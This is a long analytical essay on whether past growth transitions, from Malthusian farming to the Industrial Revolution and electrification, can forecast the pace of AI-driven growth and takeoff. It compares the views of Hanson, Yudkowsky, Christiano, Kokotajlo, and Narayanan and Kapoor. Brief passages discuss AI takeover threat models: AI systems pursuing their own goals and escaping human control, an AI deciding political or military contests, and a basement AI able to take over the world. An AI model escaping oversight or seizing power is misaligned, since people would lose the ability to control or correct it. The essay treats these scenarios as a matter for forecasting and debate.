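*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) explains industrialisation without assuming that larger populations produce more ideas. In its model, people can make the same good on farms, which need land, labour and capital, or in factories, which need only labour and capital. Knowledge of both methods improves steadily.

In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories are at first too unproductive to cover the cost of labour and capital, so everyone farms. Better farming only increases the population, which keeps wages flat. Factory methods keep improving until a factory can pay the going wage and still make a profit. Labour and capital then move out of farming, land no longer limits production, and incomes start to rise. Hansen and Prescott call this transition "inevitable", but it is inevitable in their model only because they assume that knowledge of how to run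 a factory improves for centuries before anybody runs one.

The English evidence fits the part about land well. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50% above normal. Rents rose and fell with population. This pattern ended after 1800. By 1989, output per hour in Britain was 22 times its 1780 level, although the population had grown fivefold.

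With AI, the scarce input would be human labour instead of land. Trammell and Korinek describe a model with the same structure, in which firms can build robots that do any job, but only at a high fixed cost. While wages are low, nobody builds them. As the economy grows, wages rise until robots are cheaper than workers, and investment can then expand the workforce. Full automation therefore arrives eventually if it is possible at any cost. The weak point is again an assumption, that such robots are possible.

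We can't infer the size of the acceleration from the escape from land. That size would depend on how quickly machines can build more machines, and the history of English farmland isn't evidence about that.

However, this comparison does suggest that if the economy no longer needed human labour, workers would be in the position landowners were in, with a shrinking share of a growing total. Hansen and Prescott report that the value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's national output in 1870 to 9% in 1990. A shrinking share need not mean a lower income. Trammell and Korinek point out that engines replaced horses and sailboats in most of their uses, yet real spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero.

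### Better sharing and a minimum scale

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson writes that the three great accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) "seem mainly due to better ways to share innovations". His growth-mode paper similarly suggests that industry's growth came from networks of specialists, whereas seeds and tools had once spread from neighbour to neighbour.

Some direct evidence supports this. *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2010) cites Joerg Baten and Jan-Luiten van Zanden's finding that growth in book production had a positive effect on European economic growth. The loss of bone tools in Tasmania also fits, since people in a small, isolated group have few others to learn from.

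But better sharing is not enough to make growth accelerate, though it may be necessary. Gutenberg's press dates from about 1440, and English productivity did not start to rise until about 1600. The World Wide Web made sharing far cheaper, but growth in the most advanced economies saw no lasting rise.

AI has this feature to an unusual degree. A skilled person needs years to train another, but a developer can copy everything a trained AI system has learned as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Hanson nevertheless argues that one new influence on growth is unlikely to cause another jump in the growth rate, because dozens of influences have come and gone over the last few million years and the rate has jumped only three times.

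Hanson also says that the gains spread more equally with each of the three accelerations. I put little weight on this pattern because it comes from only three cases and depends on innovations spreading beyond where they began. If a developer shared improvements only among its own AI systems, growth could rise without its rivals learning anything.

Hanson dates the next transition using a related explanation, that a faster growth mode needs an economy of some minimum size. Developing a machine costs about the same whether ten firms or ten thousand will buy it, so inventors need a large enough market. Crafts calculates that Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning mill would have returned 32.5% a year in Philadelphia, but suggests that the American market may have been too small to justify inventing such machines there. China had a large economy but did not industrialize first, so size was not sufficient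 either.

Modern AI may also have required a minimum scale. Trammell and Korinek mention the argument that recent progress came from the vast amount of data on the internet, which no earlier economy could have supplied. That could explain why AI did not arrive sooner, but not how much faster the economy will grow. It also doesn't help predict when growth will speed up, because we usually discover such a threshold only after crossing it. Nor does the explanation require thresholds to be a fixed number of economic doublings apart, which Hanson's forecast assumes.

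### Was Britain a special case?

Many historians look for causes of the Industrial Revolution that were particular to Britain. In the debate that Crafts reviews, Robert Allen argues that Britain had unusually high wages and cheap coal, so machines that saved labour and used energy were worth developing there. Joel Mokyr gives more credit to the Enlightenment, which encouraged people to apply experiments to practical problems and improved Britain's institutions.

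Allen's main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. He calculates that around 1780 a jenny returned 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and −5.2% in India, when investors would have wanted about 15%. Crafts finds that these estimates depend heavily on the details.

- At the English price for a jenny, it would have been profitable at French wages too, so low wages were not what kept the French from using it.
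- On Allen's figures, the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before anyone invented it.
- If spinners used it for half of each day on 300 days a year, instead of 40% of the day on 250 days, the French return rises to 18%.

Allen has since defended his estimates of spinners' earnings. He argues that his critics took much of their evidence from schools and charities, which selected unproductive spinners.

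Mokyr's explanation is harder to test. Allen looked at 79 inventors and found that about half had links to Enlightenment science. Such links were common in steam but rare in textiles and metals, which mattered more to the economy. Crafts replies that much of the progress came from anonymous craftsmen, who do not appear in a list of famous inventors.

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and closeness to coal explained little. This fits poorly with Allen's explanation but does not refute it. All English counties had the same national laws, and wages in a low-wage county may still have been high by French or Indian standards.

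In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant complains that people have "way too many stories" about why growth jumped. The number of explanations matters for AI because the more Britain's growth depended on a coincidence of local conditions, the less reason we have to expect the same result elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if institutions were the deeper cause of growth, we should be less confident that a larger workforce will speed it up.

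Some of the British causes also apply elsewhere. High wages make labour-saving inventions more profitable anywhere, and every country at the technological frontier has high wages. If the causes are local, the early gains will probably be local too. On Allen's account, British engineers improved the machines for some decades until they were profitable in lower-wage countries as well, and Britain lost its advantage.

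The table compares the five explanations.

| Explanation of past acceleration | Evidence that it operated | What it needs | Does AI have it? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people, more ideas | Moderate: isolated regions, lost skills in Tasmania, dense populations on good land | Researchers produce ideas, ideas raise output, output adds researchers | Yes, if AI can do nearly all work and people keep investing in it | Growth could accelerate, perhaps repeatedly; no size or date |
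| Escape from a fixed input | Good for England: wages, rents and the falling importance of land | A way to produce without the scarce input | Yes, if machines can replace labour at some cost | Growth could rise; labour's share of income would fall |
| Better sharing of innovations | Weak: book production helped, but printing and the Web brought no prompt acceleration | New ideas reach more people faster | Yes, because developers can copy what a system has learned | A weak reason to expect faster growth |
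| Minimum scale | Weak: some inventions needed large markets, but China was not first | An economy large enough to support the new method | Probably, given the data and computing power now in use | An explanation of why AI did not come earlier; no forecast |
| Causes particular to Britain | Disputed: wages, coal, skills, institutions | The same local conditions, or a general form of them | In part, since high wages still reward automation | Early gains concentrated in a few places |

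### Differences that could break the comparison

In Bartha's test, a difference defeats an analogy only if it removes something the mechanism depends on. Several differences between AI systems and human workers affect the mechanisms above, and some make acceleration more likely.

AI systems can multiply much faster than people. In Kremer's data, world population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, which means doubling in 35 years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months, or growing by 130% a year. The estimate of 10 million depends on a rough guess at how much computation a brain performs, but 130% is so far above 2% that the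 comparison would hold even if the guess were well off.

Developers could also run many copies of the best AI researcher, whereas research institutions that hire more people eventually have to take less able ones. AI systems can also run faster than human brains. These advantages strengthen the links from output to researchers and from researchers to ideas, but they also make the past weaker evidence about the size of any acceleration. In earlier transitions, the feedback loop could go no faster than people could raise children, so we can learn little from the growth rates of farming societies about a loop without that limit.

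Physical limits work in the other direction, because chips need energy and materials, and neither grows automatically with the number of ideas. But a fixed input doesn't by itself make AI critically different from earlier transitions, since they had one too. Land is fixed in Kremer's model, and growth still accelerates because a larger population keeps finding better ways to use it.

How much a fixed input slows growth depends on its share of income. In a simple model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, with technology improving at a constant rate, output grows at

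(growth rate of technology) / (1 − share of income going to inputs that investment can expand)

About a third of income today goes to inputs that can themselves be produced, mostly machines and buildings. If technology improves by 1% a year and the number of workers stays the same, output grows by 1.5%. If AI took over all labour and only natural resources remained fixed, with 5% of income, the share going to produced inputs would rise to 95%. The same 1% improvement in technology would then make output grow by 20% a year. Growth would not accelerate without limit, but it would be more than ten times as fast as before. This assumes that natural resources keep a 5% share of income. Their share would be larger if machines could not easily reduce the need for them.

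Experiments may be a more serious limit. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, adding researchers can't speed up progress beyond a certain rate. Trammell and Korinek also consider that useful ideas may depend on experience of the real economy as well as on research. In the past, the number of thinkers and the amount of experience grew together, because the extra people who had ideas about farming also had fields to try them in. AI researchers could multiply without any increase in the number of fields, hospitals or factories where they can test their ideas. This difference could be critical for Kremer's mechanism, because it weakens the link between the number of researchers and the number of ideas. It would matter less if AI also ran the factories and hospitals.

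A single job that AI cannot do could have a similar effect if the rest of production depends on it. Davidson thinks there is a less than even chance that any bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

Laws and politics can delay or prevent the use of AI, which would keep new ideas from raising output and keep output from going into more AI systems. Governments could also have obstructed factories, and Hansen and Prescott say the transition in their model is inevitable only because they leave such obstacles out. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments would generally need lasting worldwide coordination to prevent explosive growth permanently, which would be difficult because the rewards for defecting are large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. A delay in some countries would change when and where an acceleration starts, but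 not necessarily its eventual size.

AI systems might also pursue goals of their own, which could either slow growth or sustain it. If developers could not trust their systems, they would need people to check the work, and the shortage of people would again limit growth. If the systems escaped human control, they might keep building machines and doing research for purposes that no human chose.

The effect on who gains is much clearer. When farming output rose, most of the increase fed additional people, so the loop could not run without supporting human lives, though these were often poor. A loop of AI systems would need chips and electricity instead, so the economy could grow very fast without people getting any of the additional output. Earlier transitions give no assurance that people would get a share.

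## Why do people infer opposite things about pace and warning?

People who agree that AI could greatly speed up growth still disagree about how much warning they would get, meaning the time between the first clear sign of a change and the point after which nobody can do much about it. Some expect decades of warning and others expect almost none, and both groups cite the Industrial Revolution as a reason.

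### The Industrial Revolution, but faster

Christiano expects AI takeoff to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. British growth took about two centuries to reach its new rate, so AI takeoff would take between two and twenty years.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's more exact prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of 9% a year, in four years 19%, in two years 41% and in one year 100%. On this view, the world would have several years of unprecedented growth before the most extreme phase. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff and puts the chance of something more abrupt at about one in three.

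His main argument rests on how inventions usually develop. It is easier to build a poor version of something than a good one, and a poor version of a transformative AI would already be worth a great deal. Companies would therefore sell the poor version first, with noticeable effects on the economy. He uses the Industrial Revolution to illustrate the pace, but the argument depends little on it.

In the written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky instead points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers will try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky replies that the case still shows that a small change in design can produce far wider abilities, whatever caused the change.

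He is right about that, but it is weak evidence about pace. People lived as foragers for most of our species' history, and their output grew extremely slowly, so a sudden gain in ability took a very long time to raise production.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to think growth statistics would provide no warning. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change the date of the first injection. Economic output would therefore stay on trend until an AI could get around the institutions that limit growth. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that institutions hold technology back, but they find this reassuring.

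### How steam and electricity spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who think we should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Developers improve models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models remove few of the later limits. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, which would leave time to respond.

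Their best historical case is factory electrification. The economist Paul David, quoted in *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, notes that Edison and Swan had made their light bulbs by 1879 and that New York and London had central power stations by 1881. Electric lighting and factory motors did not reach half of their potential users until the 1920s, about forty years later. Productivity did not respond until then. David found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s.

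David attributes the delay mainly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through shafts and belts from one central engine. Swapping the engine for an electric motor saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and laying out the factory around the work, which made sense mostly when a firm was building a new factory.

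Steam was even slower to affect growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention, once high-pressure engines spread after 1850. Even between 1830 and 1860, British productivity growth from all sources was only 0.6–0.8% a year.

But these delays have been getting shorter. An article published by the IMF (2025) says that the productivity gains from computing were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effect of steam, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technology. Three technologies are too few to project a trend from, but they don't support a fixed delay of several decades either.

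Whether the comparison with electricity holds for AI depends on what caused the delay. An office can start using AI on the computers it already owns, so it mostly avoids the cost of scrapping old equipment, but it still has to reorganise work. Besiroglu, debating Clancy in Asterisk, argues that AI would need less reorganisation too, because earlier automation replaced small pieces of production and required many expensive changes at once, whereas an AI with all of a person's abilities could take over whole sets of tasks with fewer changes. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence about AI that assists workers, but much weaker evidence about AI that could replace them.

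### How fast are people adopting AI?

Adoption data seem to support both camps, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which uses payment records instead of surveys, finds that small firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted electricity, personal computers and the internet, and attributes this to falling costs.

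People use generative AI much less than those comparisons suggest. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 used it. Nearly 90% of those users did so every week but only a quarter every day, so about 15% of the population used it daily. Two surveys of use at work show it rising towards 50%, but a third shows a fall.

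Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function. Large firms adopt more often, so the figure is 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Executives in seven countries expect little change, according to survey data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. On balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. The executives may be wrong, particularly if the systems improve in ways they do not foresee.

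Narayanan and Kapoor think many people confuse a product's availability with its use. The 100 million people who tried ChatGPT in its first two months were curious early adopters, and a year later the number of users had apparently only doubled. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In his slides on the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

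Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* concludes that individuals are likely using language models much more heavily than before, though it describes the evidence as limited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks but only early, mixed evidence of an effect on the economy as a whole.

All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but it also fits that of their best-known opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In their scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both teams agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. If both sides expect slow adoption now, observing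 it gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from progress in AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view that AI is a normal technology, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. But they accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

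### How much warning would a growing sector give?

Suppose AI produces 0.1% of the economy's output, its output doubles every year, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. AI would then reach 10% of output in about seven years.

1. At the start, AI output is 0.1/99.9, or about 0.001, of everything else. At the end it is 10/90, or about 0.111. The ratio has to rise 111-fold.
2. Each year the ratio is multiplied by 2/1.03, or 1.94.
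3. The time needed is ln 111 / ln 1.94, or about 7.1 years.

A sector's contribution to economic growth is its share of output times its own growth rate. If AI output grows by 100% a year, AI contributes 0.1 percentage points to growth when it makes up 0.1% of the economy, and 10 points when it makes up 10%. If AI output doubles every three months instead, its share rises from 0.1% to 10% in 21 months.

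| AI's share of output | Time taken, doubling yearly | Growth of whole economy | Time taken, doubling every three months | Growth of whole economy, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Start | 3.1% | Start | 3.4% |
| 1% | 3.5 years | 4.0% | 10 months | 7.1% |
| 10% | 7.1 years | 12.7% | 21 months | 50% |

With yearly doubling, total growth is still only 4% after three and a half years. A good year without AI could look the same, so anyone watching only growth statistics would lose about half of the warning time, while someone watching the sector itself would have all seven years. With doubling every three months, going from 1% to 10% takes under a year, and official statistics arrive late and get revised.

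AI companies' revenue is the obvious comparison. Epoch AI found in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that the major companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. It therefore doubled about every seven months, a rate between the two cases in the table. A tenth of a per cent of gross world product is a little over $100 billion a year, so revenue of that size might seem to start the countdown.

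Gross world product counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of services and spends $6 billion on rented computing. Its value added is $4 billion. If a software firm then uses $2 billion of those services to make a product that it sells for $3 billion, the two firms' revenues add up to $13 billion, but their value added is only $5 billion. If the two firms merged, their total revenue would fall to $11 billion, even though they still produced the same things.

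AI revenue can also come at the expense of other sales. A publisher that switches from a translator to an AI system adds to AI revenue, but total output rises only to the extent that the publisher can now do more with the same resources. Revenue can understate AI's importance too, because it leaves out the value people get from free services. The growth rate may also not last, since fast growth is much easier for a small industry than for one that supplies a tenth of the economy.

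Some defenders of a gradual takeoff treat revenue as evidence for their view. They expect AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose that people who expect an abrupt takeoff think revenue will stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue that passes $1 billion has gone through two of the six steps, which had a probability of 4/6 under the abrupt view and was certain under the gradual view. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5 in favour of the gradual view. At $100 billion, it is 3.

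The range is the weak point of this argument, because people who expect an abrupt takeoff could also have expected AI to earn more than that first. Translation alone is said to be a $60 billion industry, and free translation software was already in use in the 1990s, so revenue above $1 billion was predictable on either view. The likelihood ratio then stays near 1 until revenue is too large to fit the abrupt view, perhaps many trillions of dollars.

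### Could the decisive event come before the growth?

Kokotajlo thinks it is a mistake to watch economic output at all. He argues that the important moment for AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. Growth is a late effect of AI's abilities, and a different set of abilities might bring about that moment.

AI might decide a military or political contest before it transforms the economy. A system that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but it might still be worth the money to a political faction that uses it as a secret adviser. Such a contest can also end sooner than an economic transformation, which would require new factories, new products and victories over established firms. Kokotajlo gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who took two years to conquer Mexico. A government might also keep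 its best systems to itself, so that they never add much to output.

Kokotajlo's historical argument uses the same period as Christiano's. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate strongly until about 1850. He says that if AI takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution, we should expect its equivalent of the conquests to come before the acceleration in growth.

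Christiano objected that world output is the wrong measure, and used population figures to show that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example.

I think Christiano's figures undermine it less than that exchange suggests. Spain made the largest early conquests, but its population growth rose only from 0.11% a year before 1500 to 0.13% a year from 1500 to 1700. An observer in 1519 could not have inferred from such a change that Spain was about to overthrow the Aztec Empire. English productivity did not begin to rise until about 1600. Growth in the leading economies may have given warning of Britain's later dominance, but it gave very little warning of the first conquests.

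Even so, the conquest of the Americas is a weak analogy for predicting what AI will do, because the conquerors' success depended partly on Old World diseases that killed a large part of the population. The example is best used to refute the claim that a decisive shift in power must first show up in growth statistics, not to estimate how likely such a shift is.

Hanson argues that the gains from each successive economic transition were shared more equally, and he treats this pattern as weak evidence against a sudden concentration of power. He was replying to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small project's basement machine goes from unnoticed to able to take over the world in perhaps a weekend. If improvements leak to rivals, no single project gets far ahead, and many people see the change coming.

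The Great Divergence between countries counts against Hanson's pattern. Within Britain, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860. Most of that increase came out of landowners' share, while labour's share changed little. Hanson's pattern also concerns where the gains ended up, but a group can lose its independence long before a technology reaches it, as happened to many of the peoples Europeans colonised.

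### Where the disagreement lies

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely about the history of technology rather than AI itself. They cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but claims that the succession of technologies as a whole keeps speeding up. Someone who studies only electricity will therefore expect a slow rise and a plateau, while someone who studies the whole succession may expect acceleration, without either disputing the other's facts. But it is easy to extrapolate too far from a long succession. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

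The positions on pace differ in the case they start from, the feature they carry over to AI, and the quantity they watch.

| | Source | Inferred feature | Quantity watched | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Industrial Revolution; early versions of most inventions | Growth rises in stages | World output | Growth well above trend while AI still cannot do many jobs |
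| Narayanan and Kapoor | Steam, electricity, the internet | Long delay between invention and effect | Depth of use | Firms change slowly even when cheap AI could do most of their work |
| Yudkowsky | Humans and chimpanzees | A small change in design brings a huge gain in ability | Capability | A sudden, general jump in ability with no comparable increase in resources |
| Kokotajlo | European conquests before 1700 | Decisive events precede growth | Control over events | AI decides political or military contests while growth stays normal |
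| Hanson | Humans, farming, industry | Gains spread more equally each time | Gap between leaders and followers | Rivals quickly match each advance |

Some of these predictions are compatible. Output could stay on trend for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while a laboratory developed a system that could do what Kokotajlo fears. Output can also understate a change in capability because of how it is calculated. Suppose people spend half their income on goods that AI then makes ten times cheaper. The same basket of goods now costs 55% as much, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If those goods become 10,000 times cheaper instead, it buys about twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes measured output, because people still have to pay for the other half of the basket.

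Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, about whether AI capabilities can advance rapidly before the rest of the economy adopts AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention, like the microscope. A developer can use such a method in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or farms to reorganise. The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rests mainly on the expectation that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that building powerful systems will require feedback from real use, which a laboratory cannot supply, but they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

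The history of electricity cannot settle this, because electric motors could not design better motors. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. More useful evidence would come from measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether that research slows when developers lack new data from outside.

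The evidence for the different views would also arrive at different times. If Christiano is right, several years of rising growth will show it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, evidence will build up with each year in which capable systems fail to transform the firms that buy them. The clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be the takeoff itself. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes checking whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or AI overwhelms them within months, but much of the warning time would have passed before anyone could apply that test. The two teams in Asterisk are working together on measures that could distinguish sooner between the futures they predict.

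## Is reasoning from causes an alternative to reasoning from similar cases?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the pace of AI takeoff partly because they disagree about how to forecast something that has never happened. Hanson looks at what past rises in growth had in common, while Yudkowsky starts from what a self-improving AI could do. They argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

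Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson wrote that they also agreed that long-term historical trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

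### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky sorts forecasting problems into three kinds. In the first kind, we can predict exactly how the parts behave. For example, engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they knew how engines, fuel and gravity behave. Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecasting the strong inside view.

Other problems, such as writing an essay or building a railway, resemble many earlier ones with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic about them. For these he recommends the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring reasons to think this time will be different.

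Yudkowsky thinks the outside view fails for the remaining events, in which the causes themselves change, because people end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. He puts self-improving AI in this group. Exact calculation isn't possible for these events either, so the best available method is what he calls the weak inside view. This means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose conclusions, where the support is strongly on one side. For example, he might say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

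Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every eighteen months to two years. In 2008 he did not object to extending the trend to 2015. He did object to Kurzweil extending it past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain, because the trend was produced by human engineers thinking at human speed. If the researchers were AIs that thought a million times as fast, they would do ten million years of thinking in ten calendar years. If computing power still doubled every eighteen months, chips would improve only about a hundredfold in those ten calendar years, which he found very hard to believe.

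A commenter on *The Weak Inside View*, the post in which Yudkowsky sets this out, replies that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation has needed more of their help just to keep the doubling time steady. The commenter adds that people who bet against Moore's law generally lost, while those who extended the graph did well. This is a good objection to a confident forecast of faster progress, because the remaining improvements may be so hard that faster thinking barely maintains the current pace. But extending the graph worked while people did most of the designing, so that record is weak evidence about what would happen once they stopped.

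Yudkowsky also gives an example that counts against his own method. He imagines an observer who had seen only stars and rocks and then saw the first molecule that could copy itself. The observer could not have predicted animals from any earlier trend. Yudkowsky thinks this would have been possible only through a detailed causal analysis, but he admits that he might have expected the molecule to reach the edge of its tidal pool and stop.

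### Where the outside view works

The terms come from the psychology of planning. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people plan too optimistically because they treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman had made this mistake himself, on a team that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years. He recalls in *McKinsey Quarterly* that he then asked a colleague how similar teams had done, and the colleague estimated that roughly 40% had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

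In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes two experiments in which people expected to finish a task earlier than they did. Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. In the second experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early, so detailed planning made the forecasts worse.

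Britain made a version of the outside view compulsory for large public projects in 2003. The method, reference class forecasting, has three steps.

1. Collect finished projects of the same type. This set is the reference class.
2. Work out how far each one went over its original estimate.
3. Raise the new estimate accordingly. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost £100 million, and 80 out of 100 earlier railways ended no more than 60% over their estimates. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the planners should ask for £160 million.

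In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) studied 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% before the rule to 5% after it. Some of that improvement may come from the larger budgets themselves, because organisations tend to spend available money, which helps a high forecast come true.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and finds a generally favourable record, but the method helps only when the past projects closely resemble the new one. For public buildings in Turkey, it gave the best forecasts before anyone had drawn up a design, but other statistical methods did better once detailed estimates existed. Choosing a narrower class makes the projects in it more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the forecast becomes less reliable.

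One point in the review favours Hanson. The outside view has its greatest advantage for projects that the local managers have never attempted. People building their city's first metro may feel that no precedent applies to them, although many other cities have built one. The feeling that AI is unprecedented is therefore a poor reason to ignore history. Still, the metro builders can look at other cities, whereas we have no other civilisation's AI takeoff to study.

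### A handful of unlike cases

Yudkowsky compares a good outside view to drawing balls from a barrel. After 150 draws, we know a lot about what the next ball will look like. This works because the new case resembles the past cases as much as they resemble each other, and because we chose them all by the same rule.

Hanson's series meets neither condition well. It combines animal brain size, human population and economic output, which have much less in common than two students' essays do. A planner with records of 100 railways can also test the method by predicting each railway from the other 99 and counting the misses, but three or four transitions are too few for much of a test.

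Hanson does not treat the series as a law. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it did not continue, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between 1/4 and 1/2, and said this would be "only one or two bits of surprise". An event with probability 1/2, such as a coin landing heads, carries one bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1/4, such as two heads in a row, carries two.

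This admission greatly weakens the forecast of growth in weeks. The combination model's 90% interval, 0.8 to 4.5 weeks, depends on the next transition resembling the earlier ones. If there is only a 50–75% chance that it will, the probability that the interval contains the true value drops from 90% to between 45% and 68%, plus any chance that the value falls there for another reason.

Hanson has since described the past transitions as a "useful if weak data-driven prior", or starting probability. He thinks no hidden law requires such events to have the same causes or to arrive at particular times. Yudkowsky attributes a much stronger position to him, that farming and industry are the "one true analogy" for AI.

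### Who picks the reference class?

People who dislike a forecast can often find another reference class that gives a different one. Yudkowsky calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". He describes three ways of classifying self-improving AI, the first from a LessWrong user called taw.

| Proposed by | Reference class | Past members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Prophecies of paradise or doom | Nothing of the kind will happen |
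| Hanson | Lasting rises in the growth rate | Human foraging, farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up |
| Yudkowsky | New ways of producing designs | Evolution, human thought | Expecting things to go on as before would be a bad mistake |

Yudkowsky offers his own reference class only to show how easy it is to come up with one. He points out that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their cases and not the others.

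Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a single precedent shows. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson takes this as a warning against expecting a small AI project to race ahead, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thinks the important factor is how directly a system's output makes it better at improving itself, and that this explains why humans took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Whether Engelbart's team belongs in the reference class therefore depends on how strong that causal feedback was.

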